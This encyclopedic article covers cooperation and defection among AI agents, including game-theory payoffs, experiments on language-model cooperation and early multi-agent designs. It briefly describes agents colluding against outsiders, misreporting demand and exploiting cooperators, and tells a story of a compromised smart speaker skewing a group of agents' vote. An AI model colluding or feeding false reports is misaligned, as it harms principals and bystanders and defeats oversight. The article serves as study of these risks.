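# Cooperation and defection among interacting AI agents

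## What cooperation and defection mean for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps. Today it is usually a language model with tools that let it search the web, run code, send messages or place orders. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents whose actions affect one another's results form a multi-agent system, even if nobody designed it as one.

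Suppose two bakeries buy flour from the same mill, and each owner, the principal, has delegated the ordering to an AI agent. The agents may never exchange a message, but when the mill runs short, one agent's order determines how much flour is left for the other. Each agent can order what its bakery needs or pad the order to be safe. If both order only what they need, both bakeries get enough. If only one pads its order, its bakery has plenty and the other closes early. If both pad, they bid up the price, and each bakery gets about as much flour as it would have anyway.

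Here, an agent cooperates when it accepts a loss or forgoes a gain in a way that leaves the other agents in the interaction better off. It defects when it takes the private gain at their expense. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. These terms describe what an agent does, whatever its motive. An agent that orders modestly out of regard for the other bakery is cooperating, and so is one that does it only to avoid trouble next week.

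### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, neither knowing the other's choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation among language models, give it these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
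| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

All four cells follow from one rule. Under mutual defection, each player has 1, and a player who switches to cooperating gives up 1 and gives the partner 2. If only one player switches, that player ends with 0 and the partner with 3. If both switch, each gives up 1, receives 2 and ends with 2.

The 2 from cooperating always goes to the partner, so each player does better by defecting. Against a cooperating partner, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. Against a defecting partner, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is better by 1 in either case, which makes it the dominant action, meaning the best one whatever the partner does.

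Most games have no dominant action, and the standard tool for analyzing them is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and this one gives each player half of what they would get from mutual cooperation.

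The public goods game extends the problem to groups. In Tewolde and colleagues' three-player version, each player in effect has one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all three players share it equally, including any who put nothing in.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.5 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 1.5 |
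| None | 0.5 | 1 |

Each contributed unit returns half a unit to its owner and gives half a unit to each of the other two players, so the contributor loses 0.5 and the others gain 1 in total. Keeping the unit is therefore dominant, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep theirs and end up with 1 each, although they would get 1.5 each if everyone contributed. A single free-rider eliminates the gain for the two remaining contributors, who get 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed. Retaliation is also less precise in the larger group, because a player who stops contributing in order to punish the free-rider takes half a unit from the other contributor too.

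### Whose gain counts

The payoffs in these tables cover only the players, but AI agents' choices also affect their principals and bystanders. An agent that gives way to the other bakery every week is cooperating at the expense of its owner, who never asked it to be generous. Two agents that jointly hold back their orders until the miller cuts the price are also cooperating, at the miller's expense. The second case is collusion, meaning cooperation among agents that harms outsiders or that their principals did not want. Judging whether agents behave well therefore requires knowing who loses from their cooperation, as well as how often they cooperate.

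In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same outcome. Two agents competing for a prize that only one can win do not want the same outcome, because each wants to be the winner. Driving is the standard example of a coordination problem, since everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both equilibria, but a mixture of the two causes collisions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, following Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

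They use "conflict" to mean any outcome, among agents whose objectives partly diverge, that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. The term therefore covers far more than fighting, including mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the overfishing of a shared lake. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models shared fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. A more everyday example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. A system could be free of conflict in this sense and still be full of exploitation. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the result of 3 and 0 is not conflict, because any change that helps the victim leaves the exploiter worse off.

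Collusion is the failure in which agents cooperate when they should not. Hammond and colleagues point to German petrol stations, where margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms that adapt to one another.

No single remedy fits all of these cases. Concern for each other would not have helped the two drivers, which already wanted the same thing, and it might make collusion between sellers worse. Three separate questions are therefore worth asking about any group of AI agents: do the agents care about each other, on what terms do they trade, and who can correct them? Mutual concern means that agents value one another's outcomes for their own sake, so the giver places some value on the 2 its partner receives. Exchange is help given in return for payment, a service or a binding promise, and it changes the payoffs themselves. Oversight means that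 people, or institutions and agents acting for them, can observe, correct and stop the agents. Which question an analyst asks first depends partly on whether they see the system as a community or as a market of separate traders.

### What laboratory games can show about language models

Most of the evidence on how AI agents treat one another comes from games like the two above. Games are useful because the experimenter knows how each action affects every player's payoff, can change one rule at a time, and can compare the result with what a self-interested player would do. Tewolde and colleagues found that in single-round dilemmas with no added rules, all six recent models they tested always defected, whether or not the models reasoned at length before answering.

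Models seem to vary much more when they play over several rounds. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models performed alike in contests and coordination tasks, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer versions did not reliably behave like older ones. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time. A bakery owner who upgraded the ordering agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini might find that it cooperated much less with suppliers.

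Whether we can infer anything about agents at work from such figures is disputed, partly because a model may cooperate only out of confusion, having failed to work out that defecting pays. Anyone who takes this for good will is falsely reassured. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave perfect answers on textbook games but did much worse on unnamed tables of numbers for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Even counting the best of four attempts, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of tables with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the two-action result from 34% to 10%, which suggests that the model was matching templates.

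That result raises a second doubt, that a model may be recalling the answer to the prisoner's dilemma instead of working it out from the payoffs. The text used to train language models includes the dilemma, its solution and decades of commentary. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this on twelve openly available models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, by changing the payoffs so that the remembered answer was wrong. In one variant of the repeated dilemma, cooperating was the better choice in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as textbooks describe, even though defecting only lost points in this variant.

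Bin Tareaf used a bargaining game as a finer test. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but Bin Tareaf gave a player who rejected 40 points, so refusing any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, close to the point at which human players usually start accepting. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the set trained to reason step by step, consistently refused offers up to 37 and accepted offers of 40 or more. This result comes from one model with an incomplete set of runs, so it is only a hint about the effect of reasoning training.

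Evidence from larger and newer models supports the same conclusion. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, paired the prisoner's dilemma with a "harmony game", in which cooperating always yields the highest payoff. An older group of models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) did not respond coherently to the difference between the games. A newer group (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated almost uniformly in the harmony game while still adjusting to the partner's conduct in the dilemma. This improvement answers much of the worry about recitation, though its cause is uncertain because the newer models differ from the older ones in training data and much else besides reasoning.

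It also helps interpret a pattern in Affonso's data. In a game with a known last round, a self-interested player defects in that round because nobody can retaliate afterward. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, the last round. This is more plausibly a response to the incentive than the reflex that Qwen3-32B displayed, because the Gemini family cooperates when doing so benefits it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso could not determine whether that reflects a settled preference for cooperating or a failure to apply the logic of the last round.

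A model's mistakes can also help show whether its written reasoning affects its moves. In a tournament that *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, each round had a 75% chance of being the last, so a match lasted 1.33 rounds on average. Gemini put the average at 4 and chose to cooperate, which would make sense in a longer match. Because the choice fit the mistaken estimate, it is decent evidence that the written reasoning shaped the move. But in the same passage, Gemini also recommended "Tit-for-Tat" by name, a famous strategy from the literature on this game. Calculation and recall are probably both involved, and the games do not cleanly separate them.

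Better reasoning has not resolved the third objection, that wording alone can change the outcome. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same payoff-maximising character to GPT-5.2 in plain prose and in a bulleted list. Pairs of agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs given the prose. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, roughly 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. Instructions in moral language raised cooperation, while changing how the agents saw the record of past rounds made little difference. GPT-5.2 also handled the harmony game well, so a model can follow incentives competently and still be affected by layout.

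Rewording a game does not always change how models play it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B still contributed generously and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, still held back when a public goods game was retold as a "community project", though the retold version was run only once. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that three descriptions of the same bluffing game had large effects, which differed between the two models tested. An earlier version of that paper reported rates of zero for some of the reworded games because of an error in the analysis.

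A cooperation rate from one model under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about AI agents in general. Comparisons between incentives provide stronger evidence, because if an experimenter changes the incentives but not the wording, and several models shift in the same direction, the wording is much less likely to explain the shift.

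## Communities and markets as models of agent systems

Researchers modeled agent systems on communities and markets before language models existed. Around 1980, computer scientists wanted networks of small computers to solve problems too large for one machine. No machine could know everything the others knew, and putting one in charge would have slowed them all down. Human groups cope with both difficulties, so researchers in the new field of distributed artificial intelligence began to copy them. *Naming the Unnamable* (Malsch, 2001) describes how they borrowed ideas such as the scientific community, negotiation and the contract.

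A multi-agent system can be modeled as a community, whose members share aims, norms and knowledge, or as a market, in which separate parties trade under prices and contracts. The early systems are a good introduction to both models because their designers had to specify exactly what one machine sends to another and what the receiver does with it.

### The scientific community metaphor

In *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981) argued that scientific research succeeds because it is concurrent and pluralistic. Many people work at the same time, often on overlapping questions, and conflicting accounts can exist side by side with no central arbiter of truth. Kornfeld and Hewitt developed a version of a programming language, Ether, to reproduce some of this behaviour in software.

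Ether had two basic elements, activities and viewpoints, which Kornfeld had introduced in an earlier memo, *Using Parallel Processing for Problem Solving*. Activities are processes that run in parallel and can pursue different goals. Viewpoints are sets of claims that belong together, such as everything that follows from one assumption. A process starts work when a certain kind of claim appears, and it needs no information about which other processes exist.

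Suppose a bakery's bread has stopped rising. One process posts the claim that the yeast is dead. A second supports it by finding that loaves made with the same yeast in another oven are also flat. A third tries to refute it by looking for a batch with that yeast that did rise. Meanwhile, other processes investigate whether the flour is at fault. Concurrency is useful here because, if the third process succeeds, work on the flour is already under way and the wrong guess about yeast has wasted little time.

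Viewpoints make pluralism workable. To prove that P implies Q, an Ether program creates a new viewpoint that inherits the claims of the original, adds P to it and tries to derive Q there. The original viewpoint never contains P, so a false assumption does no damage outside its own viewpoint. Ordinary logic lacks this protection because anything follows from a contradiction. Malsch recounts that Hewitt was also concerned with a harder case, in which two theories are each consistent but lead to contrary results. There are no logical grounds for choosing between them, so Hewitt concluded that the parties have to negotiate.

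Posted claims are permanent, so a process that starts late can still find all the earlier ones. A process that reaches a new conclusion posts it alongside the old one, as a scientist publishes a correction. Hewitt's later descriptions of the metaphor add skepticism (constant effort to test claims) and provenance (a record of where each claim came from). Every member is therefore responsible for finding and correcting errors, and a mistake is usually corrected by a member other than the one who made it.

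Real scientific communities fall short of this. Papers get lost, fads spread through whole fields, sponsors steer the work and nobody has time to read everything. Scientists also compete with one another, so a community in this sense need not be harmonious. The metaphor does not explain why a member would check someone else's claim. Human scientists may do it out of curiosity or for credit. An Ether process did it because a programmer had written it to, which was sufficient as long as the same people wrote all the processes.

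### The contract net

The contract net looks much more like a market. Reid Smith published the protocol in 1980, and Davis and Smith explained the thinking behind it in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (1981). The protocol is meant to match tasks with idle computers, which they called nodes, without a central scheduler.

Their example begins with a node that is analyzing a signal and needs a Fourier transform, a calculation that separates the signal into its frequencies. The node may lack the hardware for this, so it broadcasts a task announcement and becomes the task's manager. The announcement has four main parts: a description of the task (a 1,024-point transform), the eligibility requirement (a particular piece of hardware), the information a bid should contain (the expected completion time), and a deadline for bids.

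Idle nodes compare the announcements they have received and bid on the task that suits them best. After the deadline, the manager ranks the bids and sends an award to the winner, or rejects them all and announces the task again later. The winner becomes the contractor. It can do the work itself or divide it and announce the parts, in which case it becomes a manager too. The contractor sends its manager interim reports if the manager requests them and a final report when the work is done. The manager can send a termination message, which ends the contract and any subcontracts.

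Davis and Smith tried this on a simulated network for tracking ships or aircraft. One node contracted other nodes to map separate areas, those nodes contracted others to identify vehicles, and so on down to the sensors. Most nodes in the middle of this structure were both workers and supervisors.

The protocol borrowed bids and contracts from commerce but involved no payment. A bid described what the bidder could do and didn't include a price. Davis and Smith had modelled the protocol on a group of human experts who are used to working together, and they assumed nodes "perfectly willing to accommodate one another". Bidding for work is therefore no evidence that agents are self-interested.

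The nodes also placed no value on how other nodes fared, and they had no interests of their own to sacrifice. They helped each other because their designers had given the whole network one job. Shared aims and concern for others often go together in people, but software can have either without the other.

Shared aims were not enough to guarantee a good result. Davis and Smith gave an example in which two managers rate the same two bidders on a scale from 0 to 1:

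| | Bidder X | Bidder Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager A** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Manager B** | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both managers prefer X. The ratings add up to 1.1 if A gets X and B has to use Y, but to 1.6 if A settles for Y and B gets X. Davis and Smith remarked that this looked like a variety of the prisoner's dilemma, but it is closer to miscoordination, since neither manager wants to gain by making the other worse off, and A would presumably give way if it knew B's ratings. Sharing all the ratings before every award would fix the problem but require much more communication. Davis and Smith accepted imperfect matching because it did not seriously harm performance in a small set of experiments.

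### The benevolent agent assumption

In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) objected that virtually everyone in the field had assumed that agents have identical or non-conflicting goals and will carry out whatever tasks others request. They called this the benevolent agent assumption. Rosenschein's later account of early research at Hebrew University likewise describes the term as a label for systems whose components had "an assumed common interest".

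Some later writers used "benevolent" to mean an agent that accepts every request for help, and others used it to mean one whose goals do not conflict with those of the agents around it. The contract net fits only the second sense, because a node could always decline to bid.

Their first argument was that agents in the real world often work for different people. When two automated secretaries arrange a meeting, each has to represent its own owner's wishes, which may differ from the other's. Military vehicles from two allied armies may meet while pursuing different missions. Even enemies may both gain by avoiding a fight for now. A framework that assumes common goals cannot describe the compromises available in these cases.

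Agents can also have conflicting interests within a single project. Robots building a space station share the goal of finishing it, but one may be running low on fuel just when another needs its help. Rosenschein and Genesereth thought such robots might do better to negotiate over these smaller conflicts than to rely on their common goal.

They proposed payoff tables, communication and binding promises in place of benevolence. Each agent names the move it will make if there is no agreement, and an offer group, which is a set of joint outcomes it will accept. If any outcomes appear in every agent's offer group, a fair arbiter picks one of them and all the agents must carry it out. Otherwise, each agent makes the move it named.

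Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma names defection as its fallback and offers every outcome that would give it more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection. Each agent then offers mutual cooperation and the outcome in which it alone defects. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome they both offer, so both get 2, even if neither cares about the other. If an agent offers only the outcome in which it alone defects, which would give it 3, the offers don't match and it gets 1.

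Some of their results also depend on what an agent may assume about its partner. An agent can usually leave poor outcomes out of its offer group, since it could do as well without a deal. This is unsafe with a perverse partner that accepts the agent's favourite outcome only if the agent has also offered a bad one.

The scheme depends even more on enforcement. Once the arbiter has chosen mutual cooperation, each agent would still gain by defecting, so the deal holds only because the rules compel both agents to keep it. Rosenschein and Genesereth thus replaced the need for goodwill with a need for an authority that can enforce promises.

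Their criticism concerns the scope of systems like the contract net more than any mistake in the design. Davis and Smith had said that they were building for a single task, and they had set aside networks in which machines with different jobs must compromise. Within that limit, it was reasonable to assume that agents would help willingly. But if the same protocol connects agents with different owners, a contractor could promise a completion time it does not intend to meet, and nothing in the sequence from announcement to report checks whether a bid is honest.

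### Agoric systems

Prices offered another way to deal with agents that have different owners. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed "agoric" systems, named after the agora, the Greek meeting place and market. In these systems, programs own resources such as memory and processor time and charge one another for using them. A program that provides a service passes its costs on to its customers and may add a royalty for its author. Programs pay rent to stay in memory, and the system evicts those that cannot pay.

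They objected that some shared resources on ordinary computers belonged to nobody. Many systems divide processor time equally among running processes. If one process starts ten copies of itself, it gains ten more shares and every other process's share shrinks. This is a social dilemma like overfishing. When processes have to buy their time, the process that starts the extra copies pays for them.

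Trade also requires protection against theft. A program that can read another's contents can take its information without paying. Miller and Drexler therefore wanted strict limits on contact. A program can reach another only if it received access from its creator when it was created, received access later from a program that already had it, or created the other program itself. A computer system can make some violations of its rules impossible, rather than only punishing them as a human legal system does.

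The difference prices make is clearest in Miller and Drexler's criticism of Enterprise, a scheduling system by Thomas Malone and colleagues that resembled the contract net. In Enterprise, computers bid for tasks without money, mostly by estimating how soon they could finish. Miller and Drexler imagined two tasks competing for a fast machine with special hardware. The higher-priority task would run almost as well on an ordinary machine, while the lower-priority task badly needed the hardware. Enterprise would still give the fast machine to the higher-priority task. With prices, that task could take the ordinary machine at a lower price and leave the fast one to the other task.

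Davis and Smith's two managers have the same problem, and prices would solve it the same way. Manager A gains only 0.1 by having X instead of Y, while B gains 0.6. If X costs between 0.1 and 0.6 more than Y, in the same units as the ratings, B hires X and A hires Y. Neither manager has to learn the other's ratings. Prices convey how much each agent needs something, so they can be useful even among agents that are fully willing to help one another.

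Miller and Drexler recognised that when one person owns the computer and all its programs, money circulates inside the machine without making anyone richer, but prices still guide the programs' choices. They also expected large "firms" of programs to form inside computational markets, because negotiating every small transaction costs more than it saves. The economist Ronald Coase had given much the same explanation for why companies exist.

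Miller and Drexler disagreed with Malone about motives. Malone had argued that programmers could simply build software that does not take advantage of others. Miller and Drexler accepted that this might hold for programs written by one person or team. In an open network, though, many people with opposed interests write the programs, and some programs may evolve under no constraint except market success. A design that relies on good behaviour would then be safe only within something like a single firm.

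Common ownership is a weaker reason to expect help from language-model agents than it was from hand-written programs. Programmers in the 1980s could write their agents' motives line by line, but a company can now assemble a team of agents without having done so, and the models in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round dilemmas defected by default.

Agoric systems were mainly a proposal, and Miller and Drexler devoted a section to explaining why nobody had built one yet. They had some evidence that simple programs could trade. In laboratory auctions, people had quickly reached the optimal prices of economic theory, even though they knew nothing about one another's preferences and could only make and accept bids. Spencer Star had obtained comparable efficiency from programs with simple decision rules.

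### Market-oriented programming

*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) presents WALRAS, a working system for market-oriented programming. This method solves an allocation problem by inventing an economy and computing its competitive equilibrium, the set of prices at which everyone's plans fit together. The system is named after Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century economist who described how an auctioneer might find such prices by trial and error.

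In the basic method, the auctioneer announces a price, the agents report how much they want, and the auctioneer raises the price if they want too much or lowers it if they want too little:

new price = old price + α × (amount wanted − amount available)

The number α sets the size of each adjustment. Suppose a mill has 60 bags of flour to sell to two bakeries. At a price of p dollars per bag, the first bakery wants 60 − 5p bags and the second wants 50 − 5p. The auctioneer starts at $3 and uses an α of 0.05, so each adjustment adds five cents to the price for every bag of unmet demand.

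| Round | Price | First bakery wants | Second bakery wants | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| 2 | $4.00 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | $4.50 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 5 |
| 4 | $4.75 | 36.25 | 26.25 | 2.5 |

The shortage halves in each round, and the price approaches $5, at which the bakeries want 35 and 25 bags. If the auctioneer adjusts the price too fast, the price never settles. With an α of 0.2, it jumps from $3 to $7, where 20 bags go unsold, then back to $3, over and over.

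WALRAS improves on this by having each agent submit its whole demand curve, the amount it would want at every price. The auction can then directly find the price that balances supply and demand. Each good has its own auction, and an agent revises its bids for other goods whenever a price changes. Agents don't need to know that the others exist. The method reliably reaches an equilibrium if a rise in the price of one good never reduces demand for another. Flour and yeast could violate this condition, because a baker who buys less flour when its price rises also needs less yeast.

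Wellman's agents must also take prices as given and ignore their own influence on them, which is realistic when there are many small traders. With only two bakeries, an agent can gain by misreporting its demand. If the first bakery's agent reports that it wants ten bags fewer than it does at every price, the price settles at $4, and the bakery gets 30 bags for $120 instead of 35 for $175. By its own demand curve, the five missing bags were worth at most $6 each, so it saves $55 by giving up no more than $30 of flour. The mill takes in $240 instead of $300. A designer can rule out this misreporting when writing all the agents, but not when the market is open to other people's agents.

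Wellman's main example shows that a market's design matters as much as its presence. Two shippers must each move 10 units of cargo across a network in opposite directions, and both can use the same link for part of the route. The link becomes more expensive for everyone as traffic grows. Carrying x units over it costs 2x² + 5x in total, or 2x + 5 per unit on average, but one more unit adds about 4x + 5.

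In the first version, the shippers paid the average cost. Each sent 2.86 units over the shared link, paying about 16 per unit even though each extra unit added about 28 to the total cost. The total cost was 1,143. Wellman then added carriers, agents that owned the links and charged shippers the cost of carrying the last unit. Traffic on the shared link fell from about 5.7 units to 4.3, and the total cost fell to 1,136, the lowest possible.

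The saving is only 0.6%, though it would be larger if congestion raised costs more steeply. The shippers' payments rose from 1,143 to 1,514, of which 378 was profit for the carriers. Wellman divided that profit between the shippers, because the efficient market would otherwise have left them worse off.

### Agentic societies and agent economies

Researchers have returned to both the market and community models with the arrival of language models. Proposals such as *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Economy of Minds* treat groups of AI agents as economies. On the community side, Ko and Jin (2026), in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, imagine everyday objects that share what they observe, reach a judgment together and act on it.

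In one example, a fourteen-year-old boy, Peter, is being bullied and has told nobody. A cafeteria tray detects uneaten lunches, a school desk detects that he has withdrawn from discussions, and his phone, lamp and bed detect other changes. No single object could recognise the pattern, so they compare their evidence, vote four to one to act, and send his parents a message that he may be having a hard time.

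Ko and Jin then describe two ways the same group could fail without any defection. In one, Peter is skipping lunch and staying up late to play a game with friends. Every object reports accurately, and the group still reaches the wrong conclusion. In the other, the phone and the bed disagree, privacy rules prevent them from sharing their evidence, and the group is deadlocked while Peter gets worse.

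In the third version of Ko and Jin's story, Peter buys a smart speaker that outsiders have secretly compromised, and the lamp and bed vote to admit it to the group. The tray is 85% confident that something is wrong, but the speaker keeps reporting 20%, and the average falls below the level at which the group would act. Ko and Jin observe that the standard definition of an intelligent agent (autonomous, reactive, proactive and sociable) assumes cooperative agents and offers no defence against defection. Their only evidence is an invented story, which can show that such a failure is possible but not how common it would be.

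The speaker succeeds partly because the objects average their reports. Averaging discards the record of who claimed what and on what grounds, which the scientific community metaphor includes. A group that kept this record could notice that one member always disagreed with the rest, but it would still have to decide whether that member was lying or was the only one to have seen the truth.

Researchers have begun to test whether modeling agents as a community rather than a market leads to different predictions. The two models at least rest on different assumptions. The contract net has its own column below because it combines a market's procedure with a community's motive.

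| | Community model | Contract net | Market model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Why an agent helps** | It shares the group's aims | It shares the network's task and has time to spare | It expects payment or another benefit in return |
| **What passes between agents** | Claims, evidence and objections that all members can see | Announcements, bids, awards and reports, with no money | Prices, payments and binding promises |
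| **Who corrects errors** | Other members, by disputing the claim | The manager of the task, by rejecting bids or ending the contract | Customers, by buying elsewhere, and whoever enforces property and promises |

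## Mutual concern: when agents give weight to each other's outcomes

The simplest model of mutual concern adds one term to what an agent is trying to maximise. A self-interested agent maximises its own payoff. A concerned agent maximises

own payoff + w × the other agent's payoff

where w is its concern weight. An agent with w = 0 is indifferent to its partner, and one with w = 1 values the partner's gains as much as its own. If w is negative, the agent is spiteful and will accept a loss to make its partner worse off.

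### The threshold for cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra term changes what each outcome is worth to a player:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 + 2w | 3w |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperating partner, cooperating is better if 2 + 2w is more than 3, so w must exceed 1/2. Against a defecting partner, cooperating is better if 3w is more than 1 + w, which gives the same condition. An agent with w above 1/2 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, and it doesn't need memory, promises or a guess about the partner's move.

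The answer is the same in both columns because a player who cooperates always loses 1 and gives the partner 2. In general, w has to exceed the player's loss from helping divided by the others' total gain. In the three-player public goods game, a contributor loses 0.5 and the other two players gain 1 in total, so the threshold is also 1/2. If four players share a pot that doubles, a contributor loses 0.5 and the others gain 1.5 in total, so the threshold falls to 1/3.

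An agent with a weight of 0.4 cares about its partner, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it defects, just as an agent with a weight of 0 would, because both weights are below the threshold for cooperating. A move therefore shows at most whether an agent's weight is above or below the threshold.

Agents above the threshold are easy to exploit. Suppose one bakery's ordering agent has a weight of 0.6 and the other's has a weight of 0. The first cooperates and gets 0, while the second defects and gets 3. By the first agent's own measure, cooperating was the better choice, because it was worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and defecting would have been worth 1.6. But its owner gets 0 and would probably have preferred it to defect.

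### Where a concern weight could come from

One source is the reward that a designer chooses. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and comes to repeat those that earn reward, so the designer can include other agents' results in the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this before the era of language-model agents. They borrowed a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which for two players is

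own payoff − α × (how far the agent is behind) − β × (how far it is ahead)

The parameter β resembles guilt. It acts as a concern weight of w = β / (1 − β), but only while the agent is ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma, a β above 1/3 stops an agent from exploiting a cooperator, which corresponds to the same threshold of w = 1/2. The parameter α resembles envy and acts as a negative weight while the agent is behind. A guilty agent therefore cooperates with cooperators but never with defectors, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

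Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two simple video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. Groups of guilty agents learned to keep two members cleaning, but envy did not help. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave some unpicked. A single envious agent could preserve the apple supply by fining the others for overpicking. Each fine took 1 from the punisher's reward and 50 from the target's, so the group lost much of its reward to fines.

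The guilt or envy signal helped partly because of its timing. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the signal, it stopped helping, which suggests that it worked by giving slow-learning agents early feedback about a distant loss. They also had reason not to give every agent the group's total reward, which would amount to w = 1. Each agent would then receive reward for other agents' work and have trouble learning which of its own actions mattered.

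Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can apply the same idea to language models. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, rewarded Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, with the sum of its own payoff and its partner's. The resulting model cooperated even in a game where doing so lowered the sum. An agent that gave its partner's payoff a weight of 1 would have defected there. The training seems to have taught the model to pick the cooperative action rather than the action with the higher sum.

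Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, compared training on joint reward with training on each agent's own reward. In one of their games, two players divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. Each player knows only its own side of a rock-paper-scissors draw that decides who values the coins more. The players exchange messages and then claim coins, and the best joint result is to be honest and let the player who values the coins more take them all. Versions of Qwen-2.5-7B earned these average rewards per round:

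| | Partner trained on joint reward | Partner trained on own reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent trained on joint reward** | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Agent trained on own reward** | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma that arose from training. Exploiting a cooperator raises an agent's reward by only 0.7 and lowers the cooperator's by 32.4, so a concern weight of about 0.02 would prevent it. An agent would need a weight of about 0.43 to cooperate with a greedy partner. Training agents on their own reward still produced greedy play in all three games and in every model family that Piche and colleagues tried, including models that were initially fairly cooperative.

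Their remedy was a learning rule that encourages an agent to help its partner after rounds that went well for the agent and discourages it from helping after rounds that went badly. Agents trained this way earned 41.6 each with one another and lost only narrowly to greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0. In two of the eight training runs, the agents became greedy anyway. The agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1, so their behaviour is closer to reciprocity than to kindness.

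Instructing an agent is an easier way to make it give weight to others' outcomes, though the weight lasts only until someone changes the instruction. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers told versions of GPT-3 to be selfish, to be fair or to maximise everyone's total. The most capable version followed each instruction, and with no instruction it maximised the total, as an agent with w = 1 would.

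Models might also pick up concern for others from the human writing they train on, but people differ in how much weight they give to others' outcomes. Cera Palatsi and colleagues reused an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-round games with 121 different payoff tables. About 17% always cooperated. Another 30% cooperated only when doing so could not leave them with a lower payoff than their partner, which is closer to envy than to concern.

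Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the overall human pattern quite well, while Qwen2.5-7B stayed close to the Nash equilibrium. But Llama resembled people only when the researchers guided it through the reasoning and used another model to filter out illogical answers. When they simply asked for a choice, its cooperation looked almost random. Models may learn concern for others from human text, but that text does not seem to determine how much concern they show.

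### Generous models and free-riders

Some early language models looked generous. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The models' instructions were to earn as many points as possible. Because the opponents' choices did not depend on the models' moves, defecting in every round would have earned the most, but the models could not have known this at the start. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly cooperated, and forgave defections, when the opponent defected less than about 30% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated.

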